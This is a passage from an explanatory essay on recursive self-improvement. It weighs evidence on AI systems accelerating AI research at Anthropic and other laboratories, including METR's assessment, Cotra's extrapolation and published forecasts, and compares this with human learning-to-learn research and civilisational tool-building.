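Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups of real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that expert engineers have already tuned has much less room for improvement, and AlphaEvolve's 23% may be a better guide to the gains that remain. The comparison between models is more informative, with the result on the same test becoming about 17 times higher in 11 months. The test measures a skill that a self-improving system would need, but it doesn't show a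 complete loop of self-improvement, because people still chose the goal and wrote the checks, and the model being trained wasn't Claude.

### Agents that run research projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with one another. The score compared each method with a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers:

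share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. For example, if the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

The contest wasn't quite even, because two people working normal hours would put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This seriously limits self-improvement, because a discovery helps the next generation only if it works in the models that do the research. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which gave the agents a single number to raise.

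The experiment shows that AI can now do a large part of the research as well as the engineering, at least when someone has specified what counts as success. Many of a laboratory's projects meet that condition, but much of its other work can't be scored.

### What the laboratories report

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

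In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate of the gain from using Mythos Preview was fourfold. Anthropic thinks this is too high. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its risk assessment. It criticised the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

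Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May. A copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. In one session, Claude had to find out why a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training runs. With little guidance, it tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, and finished in about two hours a job that would normally take two or three days.

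ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic published the estimate in September, and it relies on ratings by the company's own models.

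Suppose the 26% is a share of the human effort the work would once have taken. If Claude's part then took no human time, people would still have 74% of the work to do, so this change alone would make them only about 1.35 times as productive. Any larger speedup would have to come from Claude's help with the work that people still lead.

OpenAI also reported that month that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. The company added that it shouldn't necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

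John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. He thought attempts to have AI improve AI had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, replied that the companies were now much closer to such leaps, and said the project was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Both were judging from what the companies had chosen to publish.

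### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They studied test scores for unreleased models and records of compute and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

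They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The most important public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) report these estimates:

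| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and assumptions about how task difficulty varies. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the second row better reflects the figure's uncertainty.

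METR offers two explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure how much AI contributed. It guesses that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher there told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

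Outsiders can't check most of this. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

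Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic told the public that the help from AI was substantial but had not yet doubled the pace of its research. A confidential version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a doubling, and METR calculated 1.97 times from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

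METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of compute or data, that might prevent further acceleration over the next year, and found no obvious ones. This may be its most important finding, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

The assessment covers one laboratory and mostly tasks with clear answers, but it is the best evidence so far of a self-improvement loop operating across a whole organisation. The system that improved is Anthropic's people and models together, and it appears to be progressing faster partly because of the models it made earlier.

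### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger change in what researchers can do. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument, with some of the arithmetic filled in, goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total rate. They have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half the earlier growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
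2. Better algorithms require researchers and also compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying the researchers' labour by four only doubles progress. Labour must therefore have increased by the square of 2 to 3, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is about 10-fold.

A 10-fold increase here means that each researcher can do ten days of work in one day. This is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate with one another.

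Cotra notes that 10-fold is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12-fold. METR gave these polls little weight because people answered without much thought. An employee's speed also isn't the same as the laboratory's, since an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

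The estimate is sensitive to its starting point. If Anthropic's progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, then under the same assumptions algorithms would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour would need to increase about threefold. The second step also assumes that extra labour can partly replace compute, and estimates of how much it can vary widely.

Cotra then extrapolates that if AI already makes researchers ten times faster, they will build better AI sooner, which will make them faster still. If the acceleration compounds, the simplest projection leads to superintelligence within a year. This is the third of the four claims, that the chain accelerates, and a single doubling of the pace doesn't establish it. Steady progress at twice the old rate would fit METR's main estimate equally well.

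The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offered an explanation of this kind in a later response to METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's scores did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited later from the same kind of training.

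If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, nostalgebraist argues, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's rate of improvement has doubled once. This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer.

It's a good objection, and the public data can't rule it out. METR thinks that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, and its claim that AI has since become the main cause depends largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to Brinsa, the scores of the latest internal models strengthened the case that the trend had shifted for good rather than jumped once, but nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting change. If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate, whereas if the acceleration compounds, they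 should rise faster and faster.

METR's findings surprised people who had studied the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Their surprise is a reason to take the findings seriously, but it doesn't make the longer extrapolation more reliable.

### Choosing what is worth studying

People still decide which problems Anthropic works on. METR concluded that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

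How much this matters depends partly on how much of the work is setting directions. Anthropic argues that it is only a single-digit percentage, and that progress between rare breakthroughs mostly comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If people still had to do 5% of the original work and AI did the rest instantly, research could become at most 20 times faster. For Cotra's 10-fold speedup, the parts that still need people must take no more than a tenth of the time all the research originally took.

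Such a calculation treats choosing a direction as a fixed amount of work, which is probably too generous. When experiments become easier to run, researchers have more of them to choose between. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Better judgement would also save compute, which a laboratory can't increase as easily as the number of agents.

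Anthropic tested one kind of research judgement using real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

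Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers went wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both figures applied to an ordinary session, Claude would beat the person more than half the time only if the person went wrong in at least 68% of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, because every model faced the same moments, but the judge was from the same family of models and may share their preferences.

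Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing a whole project. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's judgement still had large gaps in choosing goals. One plausible reason is that researchers get so little feedback on the directions they choose. They don't know whether a direction was good until months or years later, and they never find out what the rejected proposal would have achieved. Judging which change will raise a model's score may be easier, and it is closer to what a self-improving system would need.

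Anthropic suggests that AI might acquire research taste after lacking it for a while, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% in its own test offers some support for this, but only for decisions within a session. A laboratory can accelerate without models that have excellent taste, as long as its people choose directions quickly enough to keep the agents running. A system that replaced those people would need either excellent taste or enough compute to try nearly everything.

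### Current forecasts

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, five months earlier than in their scenario *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI.

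The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030, mainly because of AI's progress in subjects with checkable answers and what this implies for AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of this. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive in most jobs as a result, but his claim is about AI research, where he thinks those abilities matter less.

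Ege Erdil, whose estimates of the returns to research were among the lowest, remains more cautious. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The dates people give are for different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
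| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | AI research at Anthropic close to fully automated | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | More than 50% likely before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% likely before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

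Most of these forecasts draw on METR's assessment, so they are not fully independent. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, several would have to move to later dates. Todd's forecast extends Anthropic's own estimates of the share of research that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Almost any projection of such a steep rise will reach 100% soon, but the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

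Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 was high enough to require a plan.

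## Can a person become better at becoming better?

Some people may already improve themselves recursively. An experienced pianist can learn in an afternoon a piece that would take a beginner months. Learning pieces is also how pianists get better, so practice makes them better at improving. If this counts as recursive self-improvement, it is common but slows down over time. Pianists improve quickly at first and hardly at all after a few decades.

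Ted Chiang doubts that individuals recursively improve their own intelligence. In *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), he imagines someone with an IQ of 300 working out how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350, the person with 350 solving the harder problem of reaching 400, and so on. (He doesn't endorse IQ tests, but uses IQ because believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a single number.) If intelligence could be raised this way, people should already have solved the easier cases. Many people have an IQ of 130 and some have one of 160, but none of them has raised anyone else's from 70 to 100, or made an animal more intelligent. Chiang allows that it might take an IQ of 300 to raise anyone's intelligence at all. Even then, a person at 300 might be able to raise others only to 200, and the process would stop there.

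The treatment of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, is one partial counterexample. Children with the disorder usually develop a severe intellectual disability on a normal diet. Since the 1950s, doctors have prevented this with a special diet that starts soon after birth, and most treated children have IQs in the normal range. But the diet only prevents damage from a known cause. It doesn't raise anyone above the normal range or make the treated children better than anyone else at finding the next treatment. Chiang's argument also treats raising intelligence as a problem that a clever person could solve by thought alone. Nobody can yet rewrite the connections in a living brain, so the failures may reflect a lack of access to the brain as much as a lack of ideas.

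Practice can add to what people know, improve the methods they use to learn, or improve the learning mechanism itself. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### How knowledge speeds up learning

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. The master's memory was no larger, but the master had learned familiar groups of pieces over years of play, and each group took up only as much memory as a single piece did for the beginner.

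An experienced pianist recognises a chord that a beginner has to read as four separate notes. Each pattern pianists know makes the next piece easier to learn, which creates a feedback loop. But a pattern helps only with music that contains it, and pianists learn the common ones first, so someone who knows most of the patterns in a style gains little from learning the rest.

Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average. This is more likely because intelligent people are more inclined to take up chess or music, or to persist with it, than because practice improved their minds in general. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments that gave children chess or music lessons. The lessons appeared to have small to moderate effects on the children's mental abilities and schoolwork, but the effects were smaller in better experiments.

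### Learning to learn

Psychologists have discussed learning to learn since at least the 1890s, according to *Learning to Learn* (Thomas, 2019). Harry Harlow published the classic experiments in 1949. He showed monkeys two objects, one with food under it. The food stayed under the same object for several trials, though the objects could switch sides, and then he brought out a new pair. A monkey could only guess on the first trial with each pair, but that guess revealed the answer, so a monkey that knew how to use the information would choose correctly from the second trial on.

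*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that on the first eight pairs of objects, the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. On the last 112 of the 344 pairs, they were right more than 90% of the time. Since the objects were always new, the monkeys couldn't have been remembering old answers. They had come to behave as if they were following a rule to repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't.

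The new skill carried over only partly to other problems. Monkeys that had learned to tell colours apart began at chance on shapes, then improved faster than they had with colours. Variety in the training problems also mattered. In one experiment, 2,000 trials with the same six problems gave monkeys no advantage on new ones. Medin doubts that the monkeys had grasped an abstract rule, because they might have been generalising from the rewards they had come to expect.

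Harlow's result is a clear case of a learner getting better at getting better, but the improvement has a limit. A monkey that is always right on the second trial can't learn any faster, because it needs the first trial to find out which object is correct. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who wrote about learning to learn seven years before Harlow, later proposed a higher level, at which a learner improves at learning to learn. Thomas calls the implications of this level "mind-boggling" but notes that someone would first have to work out how to study it.

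People can improve their methods far more than monkeys can. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who went from repeating about seven random digits to repeating 79 after some 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and remembered digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He could still remember only about six items when the researchers switched from digits to letters, because practice had improved his method but not the memory it relied on.

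Better study methods can help a person learn more. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke asked students to read a short passage and then either read it again or write down whatever they could remember. A week later, the students who had tested themselves recalled 56% of the passage, compared with 42% for those who had reread it.

Teachers can also teach students to plan their work, check their own understanding and change approach when something isn't working. In 2018, Hester de Boer and colleagues pooled 48 trials of such lessons. Students who took the lessons scored 0.50 standard deviations higher than other students immediately afterwards and 0.63 higher at follow-up. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 69th and then to the 74th. The gains seem to last, although few studies of this kind follow students for years.

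It is less certain whether such methods work outside the subject in which students learn them. John Hattie and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of study-skills lessons in 1996, and advised teachers to teach all but the simplest memory tricks within the subject where students would use them. Chan, Mueller and Masson reported more hopeful results in *Far-Transfer Effects of Strategy-Based Working Memory Training* (2019). They taught children aged six to nine to memorise things by repeating them, thinking about their meaning, or doing both. All three groups then did better than a control group on an unfamiliar kind of problem. But the study included only 64 children, about 16 in each group.

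A better study method can help a student find the next one. Someone who learns to self-test could use it to study the psychology of memory, and discover that spreading study over several days helps. But this chain is short. When John Dunlosky and colleagues assessed ten common study techniques in 2013, they gave their highest rating only to self-testing and to spreading study over time. A student who has adopted both has already made the largest known gains.

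### Brain training

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as when adding two numbers without paper. People who have more of it tend to be better at reading, mathematics and reasoning, so increasing it might make a person better at learning. Training programs try to increase it with memory tasks that become harder as the person improves. In a 2-back task, for example, people watch a series of items and respond whenever one matches the item two places earlier.

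Practice on this task makes people better at the 3-back version, which is near transfer. If it also raised their scores on an IQ test, that would be far transfer. To detect far transfer, researchers need an active control group, whose members spend the same time on another engaging activity. People who know they are receiving training may try harder on the final test, and researchers can't separate that extra effort from the effect of the training if the control group does nothing.

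Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Their results, summarised in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, show that working memory training helped less on tests that were less like the training. People improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the tasks they had practised or very similar ones, by 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and by less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic. If the training had enlarged a general capacity, studies with bigger gains in working memory should also have found bigger gains elsewhere, but they didn't.

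The analysis did find one small gain, of 0.10 standard deviations, in adults' nonverbal reasoning. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* gives good reasons to distrust that gain. The five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people in each group. In four of those five studies, the control group's scores fell for no apparent reason, and they fell by more than the trained group's scores rose.

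*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) reports an even broader analysis, combining 14 meta-analyses that covered 21,968 people. It included memory training, music lessons, chess, video games and exercise games. The average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. When Gobet and Sala kept only the studies with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average fell to 0.00. The type of training made no difference beyond what chance would produce, although the corrected estimate for chess relies on only three samples.

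*The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) reported different results from a trial of 572 first-graders in 31 classes in Mainz, Germany. Fifteen randomly chosen classes spent half an hour on memory training every school day for five weeks, while the others had their usual lessons. The children didn't know they were in an experiment. The trained children's working memory improved immediately, but nothing else did. After six months, they were also better at geometry and at a test of abstract reasoning, and after a year they were better at resisting impulses. These later gains reached 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations. Three years after the training, they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic type of secondary school.

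This is the best evidence that such training can improve more than memory, and the delay could explain why shorter studies found nothing. But the researchers decided who got the training by class rather than by child, and 31 classes leave more room for chance than 572 children would. The figure for secondary schools comes from a survey of parents that covered only 393 of the children. Eight of the ten training tasks involved remembering shapes and positions, so geometry and a reasoning test made of visual patterns may have been fairly similar to what the children practised. One trial can't outweigh the rest of the literature, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment with young children and follow them for longer.

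### Schooling and IQ

Schooling has a better record than brain training. Intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so comparing people with more and less education would exaggerate its effect. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies that deal with this problem in three ways and together cover more than 600,000 people.

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year | Main weakness |
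|---|---|---|
| Adults with the same childhood test score but different amounts of education | 1.2 | A childhood score is an imperfect measure of ability |
| People affected and unaffected by a law that lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 | It covers only people who would otherwise have left early |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | Nobody has checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

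Changes in schooling laws provide the most convincing evidence, because the pupils didn't choose them. In the 1960s, for example, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and some districts did so earlier than others. Tests of young men entering military service suggest that each extra year of schooling added 3.7 IQ points. Across all the studies of this kind, the gain was no smaller in people tested at 71 than in those tested at 18.

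The estimate of 5.2 points partly reflects what schools teach. In those studies, an extra year raised scores by 6.2 points on tests of subjects such as reading and arithmetic, but by only 3.8 on other tests. The estimate of 1.2 is probably also too high. Suppose two children both score 100, but one was having a bad day. That child is more able, and so is more likely to go to university. A later comparison will then count ability the child already had as a benefit of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this and for the limitations of the adult test in one British study. The estimated benefit fell from about 1 point per year of higher education to 0.4, and was somewhat larger in the first two years than later.

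These gains are modest by Chiang's standard. At two points a year, raising someone's IQ from 70 to 100 would take 15 extra years of schooling, even if every year added as much as the first. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that could settle whether the gains add up this way, and they suspect that the gains eventually level off.

It is also unclear whether the extra points from schooling reflect a rise in general ability or in a number of separate skills. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common general ability, or g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten tests at about 70. A model in which schooling separately improved seven of the ten skills fitted the data better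 than models in which it raised g. The link with schooling was strongest for remembering stories. The three tests that showed no separate effect all involved holding numbers, letters or positions in mind for a short time.

*Does schooling have lasting effects on cognitive function?* (Gorman, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which skills improve. When England and Wales raised the school leaving age to 16 in 1972, the extra schooling improved working memory by a third to a half of a standard deviation, but there was little sign that it improved verbal fluency or numeracy. The two studies gave different tests to different generations, which may explain the conflict. Still, both found that schooling improved some skills and not others, which is hard to explain if schooling mainly raises g.

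The question is still open because the Scottish study is observational and, in one of its checks, the preferred model was only marginally better than one in which schooling improved both g and particular skills. But the evidence so far favours the view that school teaches people many useful things without much changing the mechanism by which they learn.

### Drugs

Stimulant drugs seem to improve mental performance only slightly. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of three of them in healthy adults. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, raised scores on mental tests by 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, a treatment for excessive sleepiness, raised them by 0.12. Amphetamine had no clear effect.

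Doing better on a short test may not mean doing better work. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people these drugs or a placebo before a puzzle in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. On the drugs, people spent more time and tried more combinations, but ended up with less valuable sets. Those who did best on the placebo tended to get the largest drop in value on the drugs.

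Even the positive effects last only while the drug is active. A scientist might get slightly more done on methylphenidate but wouldn't become noticeably better at inventing a stronger drug. No known drug gives a healthy person a lasting increase in the ability to learn.

### How skills build on each other

In 2007, the economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman proposed a model of childhood that resembles recursive self-improvement. Berger and colleagues describe its two mechanisms. In self-productivity, skill at one age adds to skill at later ages, as when a child who knows many words finds it easier to learn more. In dynamic complementarity, skill also raises the return on later investment, so an hour of teaching does more for a child who can already read.

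A simple formula with invented numbers has both properties:

next skill = 10 × √(current skill × hours of practice per day)

A child starts with a skill of 25 and practises for one hour a day. The table also shows what the child would achieve by adding a second daily hour at that stage.

| Stage | Skill at the start | Skill after one hour a day | Skill after two hours a day | Benefit of the second hour |
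|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 71 | 21 |
| 2 | 50 | 71 | 100 | 29 |
| 3 | 71 | 84 | 119 | 35 |
| 4 | 84 | 92 | 130 | 38 |

A second hour of daily practice becomes more valuable at every stage, an effect called dynamic complementarity. Yet with one hour a day, the gains in skill shrink from 25 to 21, then 13, then 8, and skill never passes 100, because doubling the child's current skill multiplies the next level by only 1.41. Practising for two hours a day only raises that limit to 200.

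Skill can grow without slowing down if practice increases with it, as it might for a child who reads more because reading has become easy. Suppose the child practises for one hour a day when skill is 25, two hours when it is 50, and so on in proportion. Skill then doubles at every stage, but so do the hours. A person can keep this up only for a while, because the sixth stage would require 32 hours of practice a day.

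In 1986 the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that good readers read more, learn more words and so become even better readers, while weak readers avoid books and fall further behind. If this loop were strong, the gap between them should widen every year. In 2014 Maximilian Pfost and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research and found no strong evidence that the gap generally widens or narrows. Schools give weak readers extra help, which could hide a widening gap, and many tests are too easy to show how far ahead the best readers are, but a strong loop should still have been easier to find.

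Evidence on schooling and intelligence supports the same conclusion. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) studied 6,567 children aged nine to eleven, some of whom started with an advantage because of their family's circumstances or genetic variants associated with higher test scores. School raised scores by about the same amount for children with and without these advantages, so the gaps neither widened nor narrowed. If the advantages made teaching more effective, the children who had them should have gained more from the same amount of school.

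Intelligence and schooling form a loop over a lifetime, since each increases the other. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* estimated both effects from genetic differences between people, which parents pass on more or less at random. An extra 3.6 years of schooling (one standard deviation) raised intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations, and the effect of intelligence on schooling was similar.

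If both effects are 0.57, a child who gained 10 IQ points would stay in education about 1.4 years longer. That would add about 3 points, which would lead to a little more schooling and another point, and so on, until the total gain settled just under 15 points. In terms of Burtsev's epidemic model of AI research, the loop has a reproduction number of about 0.3, so it increases the original gain by about half and then dies out. The true loop is probably weaker, because real people leave school only once and the genetic estimates may already include some of the feedback.

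### What this means for the four claims

A person can take a single step of self-improvement, since someone who has learned to self-test will learn the next subject faster. People can also chain such steps, but mostly within one field and only for a few rounds. The pianist's practice is recursive in this limited sense. But nobody has shown that an individual can use one gain in general intelligence to produce another, even once, so Chiang is right about this more ambitious kind of recursion.

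The evidence that human self-improvement accelerates is weak. A beginner may speed up for a while when one skill makes another possible, as when a child who has learned the letters can start reading signs and books. But in the best-measured loops, each cycle adds less than the one before, and attempts to strengthen the learning mechanism itself have mostly failed.

Everyone's learning has limits. People forget, have only so many hours in a day, and decline in ability as they age. When they die, their skills are lost, except for what they taught others or wrote down.

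## Has humanity as a whole been improving itself recursively?

What people write down outlasts them, and others can build on it. For this reason, Chiang and Chollet both argue that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisation rather than in single minds. In a 2021 essay, Chiang argues that people born ten thousand years ago could learn as well as people born today, but had far fewer tools to think with. One of his examples is Arabic numerals, which make it much easier to multiply 48 by 27 on paper than XLVIII by XXVII. He doesn't think the numerals make anyone more intelligent, any more than a wrench makes anyone stronger, but such tools help people invent better ones.

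Calculus is another of his examples. It helped Isaac Newton solve problems he couldn't solve before, but it helped later mathematicians more, because they could also use it to develop more powerful techniques. Computers are the most direct example of the loop. In 1971 engineers laid out the 2,300 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor by hand. A modern chip can have tens of billions of transistors, and nobody could design one without software that runs on earlier chips. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries rejects one of the essay's main assumptions but mostly agrees that the recursion happens at the level of civilisation.

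Chollet makes a similar case in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*. He describes civilisation as a problem-solving system that runs on a network of brains, along with books, computers and institutions. He considers science the nearest thing we have to a self-improving superhuman AI, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which speed up further discoveries.

Some historical evidence supports this view. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, often within a few years of each other. The list includes calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented. This suggests that existing tools largely determine which discoveries are within reach. Crivello replies that Albert Einstein discovered special relativity while working as a patent clerk, even though many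 physicists had better jobs and more colleagues. Individual talent probably affects when a discovery happens, but even Einstein needed the mathematics and physics of the previous century.

### Engelbart's plan to improve improvement

People developed most of these tools without planning to speed up invention itself. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to speed it up deliberately. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, he proposed treating a trained person and their tools, language and methods as one system that engineers could redesign. He doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness.

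He recommended starting with computer programmers. It is easy to test whether a program works, and a computer can read a program more easily than an essay. Above all, the researchers would be writing programs themselves, so better tools for programmers would speed up the research. Engelbart called this positive feedback "regenerative". His plan had three stages:

1. Four to six people build tools for the kind of programming their own research requires.
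2. They use each tool immediately to help build the next, starting with the quickest gains.
3. Once this works, one group keeps improving the researchers' tools while another adapts the results for people outside the laboratory.

Engelbart later described the same idea as three levels of activity, explained in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*. In a hospital, for example, the A activity is treating patients. The B activity improves how the hospital treats them, perhaps by introducing a checklist that prevents infections. The C activity improves the B activity, such as by finding a faster way to test whether a new checklist works. According to the institute, C is "barely a blip on the radar" in most organisations.

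A hypothetical example shows why Engelbart cared about C. If the B activity makes a hospital 5% more productive every year, productivity rises 1.6-fold in ten years. If the C activity also raises the rate of improvement by one percentage point a year, from 5% to 6% and so on, productivity rises 2.5-fold over the same period.

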